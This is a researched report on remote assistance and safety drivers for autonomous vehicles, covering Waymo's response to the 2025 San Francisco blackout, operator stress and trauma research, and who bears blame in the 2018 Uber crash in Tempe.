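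On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that a car may first request a confirmation check from a remote assistant. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

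Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above usual, assistants took longer to reply, and some cars sat at dark intersections waiting for a reply.

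Waymo's software usually resolves its own requests before anyone answers, but at the traffic lights that had lost power, cars that had requested a check waited for a person to respond. The company had therefore made its cars most dependent on assistants in a situation that could affect hundreds of cars at once.

The filing does not explain why the surge occurred about five hours after the first signals failed. The sun set just before 5 p.m., so darkness may have made the intersections harder for the software to interpret, and Saturday evening traffic was probably building, but both explanations are guesses.

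The city's side of the story comes from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on police, fire and emergency dispatch records. Combined with Waymo's filing, it gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals fail |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo to make room for other crews |
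| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests to remote assistants surge |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out toward 7th and Natoma streets; a disabled Waymo blocks its way, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
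| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | Reports of problem cars reach their peak |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or longer and, under the state's definition, required outside help before the car could proceed. Waymo says that some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion or erratic drivers, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or first responders had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, puts the number of retrievals at 63 or more. It also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

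City records list 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymos blocked vehicles run by Muni, the city's transit system, delaying one by 41 minutes. First responders recorded that they moved cars in at least four incidents, while Waymo said it knew of two. Fortune (2025) describes a resident who found five Waymos crowding the intersection outside his apartment. His Uber driver had to swerve between them to pick him up.

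The true number of incidents is probably higher, because the emergency left city staff little time to write reports. The city concedes that it can't fully separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout. Dispatchers took about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day, and the large majority of calls had nothing to do with robotaxis.

Delays on Waymo's hotline for first responders made matters worse. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. In the end the mayor contacted Waymo directly. Waymo later told city supervisors that the surge in assistance requests, which had left cars standing in the road, had also slowed the hotline, so people trying to report a blocked ambulance had to wait.

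Waymo had some warning that this could happen. During an earlier emergency on June 8, 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response, and that too required a message from the mayor.

Suspending the service did not clear the streets quickly, since the reports peaked afterward. A car with no passenger still has to cross dark intersections to reach a depot or find somewhere to park. Waymo might have avoided much of the trouble by suspending service in the early afternoon, but its cars were handling the conditions well then, so it would have had to act on a forecast.

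### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals. It can also mark part of a city as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of confirmation requests. At a hearing of city supervisors in March 2026, the company described more training for emergency hotline staff and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

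Reducing the requests is the most promising of these changes because it removes the surge. But if a car no longer requests confirmation, nobody will correct it when it misjudges the intersection. Waymo's record of 7,000 crossings suggests that its cars usually judge intersections correctly, though the company has not published how often an assistant told one of them to wait.

It is harder to judge whether Waymo has enough people for the next emergency. At the hearing, it declined to tell supervisors its ratio of operators to vehicles, how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would increase its capacity to respond.

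### Later mass stoppages

On March 31, 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. A traffic police officer said at least 100 were affected (Reuters, 2026), and the police blamed a "system failure." Some stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Nobody reported an injury, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes videos in which other vehicles had rear-ended stopped robotaxis.

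Nothing in these accounts suggests that Apollo Go ran short of remote staff. If the cars could not move, more remote staff would not have restarted them, and the company would have needed people on the road. A staffing ratio that counts only remote workers therefore doesn't show whether a company can handle this kind of emergency.

On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront to watch fireworks. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the event's only parking area and blocked it for hours. By the end of the show, others had stopped in traffic lanes, and Muni shuttles could not get through. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) cites a New York Times report that some people were stuck behind the cars for over three hours.

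Published accounts do not show whether Waymo's assistants were overloaded that night. Sam Gebler, who leads the city's firefighters' union, told KQED that when Waymos travel in a line and the first one doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights." A slow answer to the first car can therefore immobilize several others that never requested help.

Waiting also drains the battery. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* reports that tow trucks had to remove several cars that, according to Waymo, had run out of charge in the traffic. An assistant could have helped such a car earlier in the evening, but not once its battery was empty.

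Floods have since caused similar trouble. On November 18, 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service at about 11 a.m. because of heavy rain, after videos showed one of its cars stopped in a flooded crosswalk, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026). CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes another disabled car blocking a flooded stretch of Bayshore Boulevard. A blackout alert would not have helped, because each fix addresses a cause the company has already encountered. A more general safeguard would detect any sudden rise in requests from one area, whatever the requests are about.

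### Why stopping is not always safe

Interiano wrote that Aurora's trucks should remain safe even if a specialist fails to respond, because they would carry out a maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. This argument is convincing for one truck with a clear exit ahead, but much weaker for several cars on a narrow city street with no free curb.

Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, argue that the minimal risk condition rests on a questionable assumption. It reduces the risk that the car will hit something, but only if everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle. They collected public reports of cases where others could not:

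- In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the North Beach neighborhood of San Francisco, in narrow streets where they blocked traffic and could not clear the way.
- In 2024 several autonomous vehicles in Austin pulled over because of severe weather, as their makers intended, but in places that partly blocked traffic, including a ramp.
- In 2026 an autonomous vehicle in Austin stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew until first responders moved it.

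None of these cases involved a collision, so comparing crash rates would leave them out. Yet an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late can do far more harm than a minor collision.

The collection shows that such failures happen, but not how often. Tandon and colleagues drew on news stories, hearings and court documents, which favor dramatic incidents, and they don't give the number of trips or ordinary stops for comparison. Some of their cases are not about stopping, including one about a car driving at night without headlights.

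Moving a stopped car can take several attempts. According to SFMTA, firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to a company representative through the car's exterior speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release the car for a firefighter to drive. When many cars need help at once, firefighters depend on a representative who may be dealing with dozens of other cars.

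Tandon and colleagues want cars to understand gestures and spoken instructions from police officers and firefighters, and they also see a role for more remote guidance. Cars that understood these instructions would reduce the load on assistants, because people at the scene could direct them. More remote guidance would help a single stranded car, but in a blackout it would send even more requests to the same 70 people.

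## What the duty to intervene does to operators

A surge of requests is hard on operators, but the work can be stressful on an ordinary day too. Operators may have to watch for long periods when almost nothing happens, then act suddenly. They are responsible for other people's lives, and a few have to live with a death or serious injury. Safety drivers face all of these stresses. Remote assistants mostly don't have to keep watch, because cars send them requests, but the other stresses can still affect them.

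The evidence on these stresses is uneven. Psychologists have studied prolonged monitoring for decades, and there is good research on trauma in other jobs. Safety drivers and remote drivers have described their work in interviews and surveys. Journalists have interviewed a few robotaxi remote assistants, but there appears to be no published data on their health.

### Why watching is tiring

In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) reviewed the research on watching for rare signals and concluded that the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention over time, results from hard mental work. The watcher has to keep comparing an uneventful scene with what a problem would look like, without a break and without knowing when the problem will come. In their account, this uses up mental resources faster than the watcher can restore them. Psychologists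 had previously thought that the task was easy and that attention faded because people were under-stimulated.

In laboratory tests cited by Warm and colleagues, blood flow in the brain's main arteries fell over the course of a watch as detection got worse. People also reported feeling less engaged and more distressed after the tests, and these changes were larger when the task was harder. Grier et al. (2003) also say that vigilance tasks impose a substantial workload and can be highly stressful.

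Keeping watch is not always exhausting. In one 40-minute test, people rated their workload around the middle of the scale, although their frustration rose steadily. Helton and Russell (2015) describe a continuing disagreement over whether overload or boredom explains the effects of keeping watch, as well as attempts to combine the two theories. The dispute matters in practice because an extra task might help a bored operator but would make things worse for an overloaded one.

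The best evidence from driving comes from *Work with AI and Work for AI* (Chu, Zong and colleagues, 2023), a study based on interviews of about an hour each with 26 safety drivers from eight Chinese companies. Of these, 24 said that supervising an automated car took much more attention than driving manually. "It's very brain-intensive," one said, and added that he felt very tired at the end of the day.

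Few of the drivers said their attention faded, and some said it improved the longer they drove, the opposite of what Mackworth found with his clock. Chu and colleagues suggest this is because the drivers took regular breaks, usually drove for no more than an hour at a time and worked on busy city streets. They also acknowledge that drivers may not have wanted to admit to lapses. Interviews are good evidence of how tiring the work feels, but they don't reliably measure how many hazards people miss, because a driver can feel intensely alert and still be slower to notice a problem than an hour earlier.

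The quality of the software affects the driver's mood. One driver often ended the day in a bad mood while working for a company whose cars frequently braked abruptly and got into conflicts with other road users. The same driver felt much better at a second company, whose cars drove more smoothly. But smoother cars fail less often, which makes their failures easier to miss.

### What workload scores measure

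Most studies of operators' workload use NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart of NASA and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After finishing a task, people rate it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, they also go through all 15 possible pairs of scales and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The score is then

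workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆)/15,

where *r* is the rating on a scale and *w* is the number of times the person chose that scale. Many researchers skip the pairs and simply average the six ratings.

A single score can hide large differences between jobs. In this example, which uses invented ratings from 0 to 100, a quiet watch and a rush of requests have the same average:

| Scale | Quiet watch | Rush of requests |
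|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 55 | 70 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 15 | 85 |
| Performance (higher is worse) | 45 | 30 |
| Effort | 65 | 60 |
| Frustration | 80 | 20 |
| **Average** | **45** | **45** |

More staff would help the second operator but might make the first one's shift even duller.

NASA-TLX also leaves out much of what makes an operator's job stressful. It covers a task the person has just finished, so it can't detect poor sleep, the effects of a traumatic event or strain that builds up over months. Only the frustration scale mentions stress, and it combines stress with irritation and annoyance. No scale covers the fear of hurting someone. Researchers disagree about what workload scores mean. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) addresses the divergence between different measures of workload, and *Should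 we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) reviews the theoretical and methodological issues with the questionnaire.

A recent experiment shows the uses and limits of these scores. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked 18 students and research staff to monitor a simulated automated car and a simulated drone. In each trial, the vehicle traveled by itself for about ten seconds before up to three others converged on it at 15 meters per second. Participants tracked these hazards using screens, a vest that vibrated in the direction of each hazard, or both. They then reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order.

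| | Screens only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average workload, car | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.81 |
| Average workload, drone | 5.44 | 5.53 | 5.79 |

Monitoring the drone was clearly more work than monitoring the car. Hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights around the drone, compared with eight around the car. People rated their own situation awareness higher with the vest, and their workload did not increase significantly. But the experiment was too small to rule out an increase, and people may feel more aware of a situation without understanding it better.

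This is weak evidence about stress on the job, which Wang and colleagues did not measure. The participants had no deadline and did not have to intervene. They knew that hazards would appear within seconds, whereas a safety driver may wait all day for one. Wang and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to longer or quieter periods of monitoring.

### Sudden demand

Operators may have to go from doing very little to dealing with an emergency. Tank crews have a similar problem. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, notes that these crews spend much of their time watching for rare events that require sudden action. According to the chapter, people are poorly suited to this, especially when they have slept badly.

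A loud alarm can trigger the startle reflex, which makes a person blink and tense up and makes their heart rate jump. The reflex lasts about a second, but it can disrupt thinking for longer. Surprise is different because the person has to replace their idea of what is going on before they can choose what to do. A takeover request can cause both. A message on a remote assistant's screen is unlikely to startle the assistant, but its contents may surprise them.

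Surprise affects even trained pilots. In 2013 Casner and colleagues put 18 airline pilots through three emergencies in a simulator, including a stall and an engine failure. The pilots generally responded well when the emergencies came the way they had practiced them, but more slowly and less appropriately when the same emergencies came unexpectedly.

Stress also narrows attention. Weltman and colleagues showed this in 1971 by putting volunteers in a pressure chamber and leading them to believe that the pressure was rising as it would in a 60-foot dive, though it stayed the same. The volunteers did as well as a comparison group on a task directly in front of them, but missed more lights at the edge of their vision. A driver whose attention narrows this way may see the crash ahead but miss a motorcycle alongside. Many drivers in Gold's takeover experiment failed to look over their shoulder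 before changing lanes, although lack of time alone could explain that.

People under stress may also decide too soon. In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan gave about 100 students a multiple-choice test and threatened some of them with electric shocks. The threatened students more often chose an answer before looking at all the options, and they went through the options less systematically. A remote assistant who answers a question about a school bus before checking every camera would make the same kind of mistake. Nothing published about the Austin case shows whether the assistant was under stress.

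These experiments used artificial threats. Acute stress can also speed up a simple, well-practiced action such as braking. It is more likely to harm performance when the right action depends on working out what is happening, as it does in most of the cases that software leaves to people.

Safety drivers' accounts fit this pattern. In Chu's interviews, 21 of the 26 drivers said they would rather take control in a risky situation even if the car's decision might be correct. One said he could not think about the company's requirements when in danger, and another said he felt relieved and safer holding the wheel. Taking over by instinct is sensible if the car is about to hit something, but it could also interrupt a maneuver that would have avoided a crash.

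TaskUs, an outsourcing company, interviewed field staff, who go to vehicles in person, and found a similar combination of long waits and sudden emergencies. The staff found it hard to stay alert while waiting, and emergencies then caused spikes of stress and fatigue. They also had to make high-stakes decisions without immediate backup. TaskUs's published summary helps identify the problem, but readers can't judge how common it is because the summary doesn't give the number of interviews.

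### Responsibility and control

In 1979 the American sociologist Robert Karasek proposed that the strain of a job depends on how its demands combine with the worker's control over it. Demands include the pace and amount of work. Control means having a say in how to do the work and being able to use one's skills. The model sorts jobs into four types:

| | Low control | High control |
|---|---|---|
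| **High demands** | High strain (a worker on a fast assembly line) | Active (a surgeon) |
| **Low demands** | Passive (a night watchman) | Low strain (a repairer who sets their own pace) |

Karasek argued that job demands prepare a person to act, and that strain builds when the job gives them little freedom to do so. Surveys in the United States and Sweden supported his prediction that workers with high demands and low control would report the most exhaustion and depression. Kivimäki and colleagues (2012) pooled data on about 197,000 European workers and found that those with this combination had a 23% higher risk of coronary heart disease. The increase is modest, and an observational study cannot establish that the jobs caused it.

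Later reviews have found stronger evidence that high demands and low control are each harmful than that control offsets high demands. Giving operators more control may therefore help them without making an excessive workload safe.

Remote assistants usually have little control over their work. They can't choose which requests to take, they may be limited to answering yes or no, and the software may reject their answer. The demands on them vary much more. In the earlier staffing example, 70 assistants with an average of 25 requests in progress are busy about 36% of the time, which is closer to Karasek's passive job. If the average rises to 65, they are busy 93% of the time, and their job fits his high-strain type much better.

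Even a very bad evening does not make a job high-strain, because the model describes conditions over months or years. A company that regularly keeps its assistants busy nearly all the time is a greater concern. Wong, in *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the number of vehicles per remote worker could rise from six to 26 by 2035. Workers would then have less time between requests, unless each vehicle's need for help falls in proportion.

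Safety drivers have little control over their job, even though they have full control of the car. Chu and colleagues found that some companies told drivers to delay taking over so that engineers could see what the car would do, while others told them to take over at the first sign of trouble. Drivers also had no say in whether the software was ready for public roads. Engineers often gave them only a rough idea of what had changed in a new version and did not know when it might malfunction. One driver, who said he prayed every morning to come home safely, nearly hit an obstacle while testing a car that an engineer had told him was fixed.

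Karasek's model was not designed to measure the strain of being responsible for someone else's life. Someone sorting parcels and someone judging whether a car should pass a school bus could have the same pace of work and the same freedom to choose, but the second also has to worry that a mistake could kill someone. The model therefore probably underestimates the strain on operators.

Interviews give some idea of this additional strain. Yu Fei (a pseudonym), a remote assistant at Pony.ai, told Wong that the job felt different once an experienced colleague was no longer supervising her, even though others were still nearby. "You were truly responsible for the vehicle," she said. Another assistant had worried during training about selecting the wrong guidance. Yu and her colleagues evidently feel responsible for what happens even though they don't steer the cars.

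Safety drivers also risk punishment. Eight of the 26 in Chu's study said their companies would punish or fire them for accidents. Chinese traffic police deduct points from the safety driver's license even for violations that the software caused. One driver said his company paid some compensation but could not restore the points, and a poor record can make it harder to find another driving job. Two-thirds of the drivers thought their company assigned responsibility unfairly.

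One driver said that if he took over just before an accident, the company might decide he had helped cause it, but if he did nothing, he would have failed to do his job.

Safety drivers also felt strain because they worried that they were helping to develop a technology that would eliminate their jobs. One wanted the software to improve enough to make the work easier, but not enough to replace the drivers.

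### Stress among remote drivers

For *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, Hardin, Salvini and colleagues surveyed 16 people whose main job was remote driving and interviewed four. Of the 16, 69% said remote driving was more stressful than driving in the vehicle, and none said it was less stressful. Participants mentioned the limited field of view, motion sickness, and the difficulty of judging distance and speed.

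Losing the connection was especially frightening. The cars could carry out an emergency maneuver on their own, but a driver could still feel "completely disempowered" until communication returned. Some drivers also feared that an accident could damage their company and the whole industry, and one feared going to prison if a technical failure led to a death.

Long or stressful sessions could cause headaches, eye strain, back pain and stiff necks. One driver felt physically exhausted after six or seven hours, even with breaks. Most drove for no more than two hours at a time and took a 10- to 15-minute break every hour. Fatigue seemed to lessen with experience but remained high.

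Remote driving also had advantages. The office was safer and more comfortable than a car, and a colleague could take over the vehicle during a break. The interviewees said that women felt safer working remotely because passengers and passers-by could not threaten them. The drivers also said they felt a strong sense of community, partly because the job was difficult.

This evidence is useful, but the sample is small and self-selected. Hardin and colleagues contacted 35 people, and fewer than half completed the survey. The findings are most relevant to Tesla's remote drivers, although their 10 mph limit probably makes the work less stressful than driving in city traffic. The findings are much weaker evidence about an assistant who chooses a route for a stopped Waymo.

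### After a death or serious injury

Some operators will see someone die or suffer a serious injury. A person with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) spends more than a month reliving such an event, avoiding reminders of it and feeling on edge. Nobody appears to have measured how common PTSD is among safety drivers or remote assistants, so the best available evidence comes from train drivers and military drone crews.

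Train drivers sometimes hit people who have jumped or fallen onto the track, and they usually can't stop in time. Farmer and colleagues (1992) interviewed London Underground drivers a month after such incidents and found that 16.3% had PTSD and 39.5% had other conditions, such as depression or phobias.

Drone crews are more like remote assistants in that they see distant events on a screen. Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators and found that 4.3% reported symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD. This was lower than the 10–18% typically reported for troops returning from deployment. Otto and Webber (2013) compared the medical records of 709 Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for age, deployments and other differences, they found no significant difference in the rate of mental health diagnoses.

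The train figure covers only drivers who had recently hit someone, while the drone figure covers operators in general, including those who may never have seen anyone killed. Drone crews may also hide their symptoms to protect their careers. The figures therefore don't show that a screen reduces the risk of PTSD by about three-quarters.

Both groups differ from robotaxi operators in ways that could make the operators' risk higher or lower:

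- **Physical presence:** A train driver sees the person directly and may feel the impact. A safety driver may too, but a remote assistant sees only what the cameras show.
- **Choice:** A train driver usually can't avoid the collision. A remote assistant who sent the car the wrong way, or a safety driver who looked away, may believe that they could have.
- **Intention:** Drone crews may kill people deliberately and watch them for hours beforehand. A robotaxi operator would be dealing with an accident.
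- **Preparation:** The military selects and trains people for work that may involve killing. A robotaxi assistant's training is mainly about helping cars and passengers.

Waymo's listed checks on remote assistants include driving records, criminal background checks, drug tests, and assessments of color vision and spatial recognition, but no assessment of how they handle stress. Hardin and colleagues found that training for remote drivers also largely lacked preparation for stress and screening for people at high risk of a bad psychological reaction. Such screening would have to be careful because nobody can reliably predict who will develop PTSD.

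Serious crashes are rare enough that few remote staff are likely to deal with one. If two remote workers had dealt with each of Waymo's three or so serious crashes in 271 million miles, and one in six had developed PTSD, there would have been about one case. The true number could be higher, because staff also deal with minor collisions and other people's emergencies. But PTSD still seems more likely to be a serious problem for a few people than a common one across the workforce. At Waymo, the risk probably falls mostly on the Event Response Team.

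### Moral injury

Moral injury is lasting psychological harm from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's deeply held moral beliefs. Brett Litz and colleagues developed this definition in 2009 from work with war veterans. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay had earlier emphasized betrayal by someone in authority. Moral injury is not a formal psychiatric diagnosis. It can occur alongside PTSD, which is more closely associated with fear, but its main features are guilt, shame and a loss of trust.

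If a remote assistant told a car that a school bus had no active signals and a child then stepped into the car's path, the assistant might suffer moral injury. After a fatal crash, a safety driver might feel guilty about looking away, betrayed by a company that had put unsafe software on the road, or both.

There is no good estimate of how many operators suffer moral injury, but safety drivers clearly feel a moral duty to intervene. Some of the companies in Chu's study accepted full responsibility for a crash if the driver had not touched the controls. Drivers could avoid responsibility by doing nothing, but those who discussed this said they would take over anyway. "I'll take over even if I can't save it," one said. This is admirable, but it means a company can't relieve a driver of guilt just by changing its liability rules.

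Many people would feel terrible about a death they had played some part in, and most would gradually recover. Guilt or loss of trust after a crash becomes a moral injury only when it persists and makes it hard to work, sleep or be with other people.

### The case that the job is mostly routine

Remote assistance may well be less stressful than driving for a living. Assistants work in an office with colleagues nearby, and a crash can't physically hurt them. The car has often stopped before they see it, and much of the work has little to do with driving. The Pony.ai staff whom Wong interviewed reminded riders to fasten seat belts, asked them to close doors and returned lost earphones. The cars can now pass parked vehicles and street-cleaning trucks that once required a call for help.

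Even the worst shift Wong describes did not involve an emergency decision about where to drive. In September 2025, Pony.ai's robotaxis pulled over on their own because of a hailstorm in Beijing. Yu spent several hours checking that the cars had stopped safely and calling the passengers inside, which she found "tense and incredibly busy."

Routine calls can still be tiring. Yu took a call from an angry passenger who turned out to be frightened because the car had made a normal U-turn in fast traffic. Calming people down all day is emotionally demanding, as in any call center, but the stress is different from that of making a decision that could kill someone. As the software improves, more of the job may become customer service.

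All five of Wong's interviewees still work at Pony.ai and three have become team leaders, so the article does not include anyone who found the job unbearable and quit. It is also hard to check how routine the work is elsewhere, because American companies would not give their intervention rates to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

Evidence on related jobs is also limited. *Navigating the Last Mile*, an interview study about remotely supported delivery robots, notes that little is known about the real-world experience of operating them.

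An ordinary shift as a remote assistant is probably less stressful than one spent driving remotely or supervising a test car, because the assistant doesn't have to steer using delayed video or watch a road for hours. But average stress can be low even if a few shifts are very bad, and an assistant who spends most of the day dealing with seat belts may be less prepared for a serious collision. To find out how common lasting harm is, researchers would need to follow assistants for a year or more, including those who leave, and compare them with taxi drivers and call-center staff. Companies could start with their own records of sick leave and resignations.

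## Who is blamed when an intervention fails

Operators often feel responsible for a crash, but that doesn't settle whether others should blame them. Philosophers since Aristotle have generally held that blame is fair only if the person could have acted otherwise and knew, or was in a position to know, enough to see that they should have.

Someone who fails these conditions at the moment of harm can still be to blame for an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he chose to drink before driving. Philosophers call this tracing, because it traces the blame back to a time when the person had control.

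A driver who supervises an automated car controls the wheel and brakes and knows they must watch the road. But they can do little if the car swerves and leaves them half a second to react, and they may not know which situations the software handles badly. Research on attention also suggests that hardly anyone can watch a reliable system for hours without a lapse. Blaming a driver whose mind wandered would be harsh, though it would be much fairer if the driver had been watching a film.

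A remote assistant often has more time than someone in the driver's seat, but less control and a poorer view. An assistant who glances at a clear picture of a red light and answers "green" can fairly be blamed for the mistake. If glare hides the light and the screen offers no way to answer "I can't tell," whoever designed the screen is more to blame than the assistant. If the car never sends a request, the assistant can't fairly be blamed for what the car does.

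### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. There was no crosswalk, but street lamps lit the area. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, had been driving itself for 19 minutes, and its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was the only person inside. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

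The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. The software never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
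| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been. Without that record, it treated her as stationary or assumed she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. Uber had also not designed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, although its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. It did train safety drivers to watch for such pedestrians, which in effect left this case to them.

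The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such an emergency, so that false alarms would not make the car brake hard. The car gave Vasquez no alert during that second. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. By then it was too late to prevent the collision, so the car did not brake hard.

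The one-second delay probably mattered less than it seems, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. If the car had started braking within that limit 1.2 seconds before the impact, it would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. With the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. These rough figures are based on the recorded speeds and ignore any lag in the brakes. The more serious failure came in the four seconds before the delay, when the software had detected something but did not work out where it was going.

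### The safety driver and her employer

Records from a video service show that a television program was streaming to Vasquez's account throughout the trip. Before setting off, she put her phone at the bottom of the center console, out of view of the camera that filmed her. She looked down in that direction for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no input at the time.

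The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. That is probably enough for most people who are already watching the road, but in Victor's test-track experiment, more than a quarter of drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at.

Vasquez bears some of the blame. Uber prohibited phone use, and she could have watched the road before the last second, by which time she could do almost nothing.

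Uber had made such a lapse more likely by having drivers work alone. Until the fall of 2017, its test cars carried a second person, who recorded the software's mistakes. After a new tablet simplified the recording, Uber gave that job to the driver as well, which allowed it to run more cars. A second person could have spotted a hazard and would have reminded the driver of her duties.

The company could have caught phone use with its cameras, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule, fired nine and retrained the other nine. Managers therefore knew that some drivers broke the rule. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's videos before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a performance award.

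Uber's self-driving division also had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations handled safety as an extra duty.

Several changes might have prevented the crash, and Uber controlled most of them:

| Change | Who could have made it | Evidence that it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | Vasquez | The NTSB's estimate of 2 to 4 seconds to respond |
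| Leaving Volvo's own emergency braking on | Uber | In Volvo's simulation, the car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three |
| Software that expected people to cross anywhere and remembered their movements | Uber | In Uber's simulation, a later version braked more than 4 seconds before the original impact |
| Keeping the second crew member | Uber | No test |
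| Checking the videos regularly | Uber | No test |

Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking during autonomous driving because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between two sets of commands. Uber solved both problems after the crash. The simulations come from companies with a stake in the results, and Volvo's assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard Volvo, which either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

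The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by methamphetamine. The NTSB does not assign blame, so the order of these findings is not a ranking of guilt. All six of its recommendations went to institutions, including Uber, Arizona and NHTSA.

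Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, added a statement calling the crash "predictable and avoidable." He accused Uber as well as Vasquez of complacency, because the company had removed the second crew member when testing seemed to be going well.

### What happened to Uber and Vasquez

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona, according to Fortune (2019). The decision on criminal charges went to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of Yavapai County, because the prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had worked with Uber. In a letter of March 4, 2019, Polk (2019) found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that she gave no further explanation. Shepardson and Somerville (2019) reported that she recommended that police investigate Vasquez further.

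Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Billeaud and Snow in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*. A court can reclassify the conviction as a misdemeanor if she completes probation. IoT World Today's *Uber Driver Pleads Guilty in Self-Driving Crash* reports that her lawyers had argued that Uber should share legal responsibility because it had not required a second employee in the car and had deactivated the emergency braking.

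*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. An attentive driver would have had more than an instant to respond, which weakens this objection.

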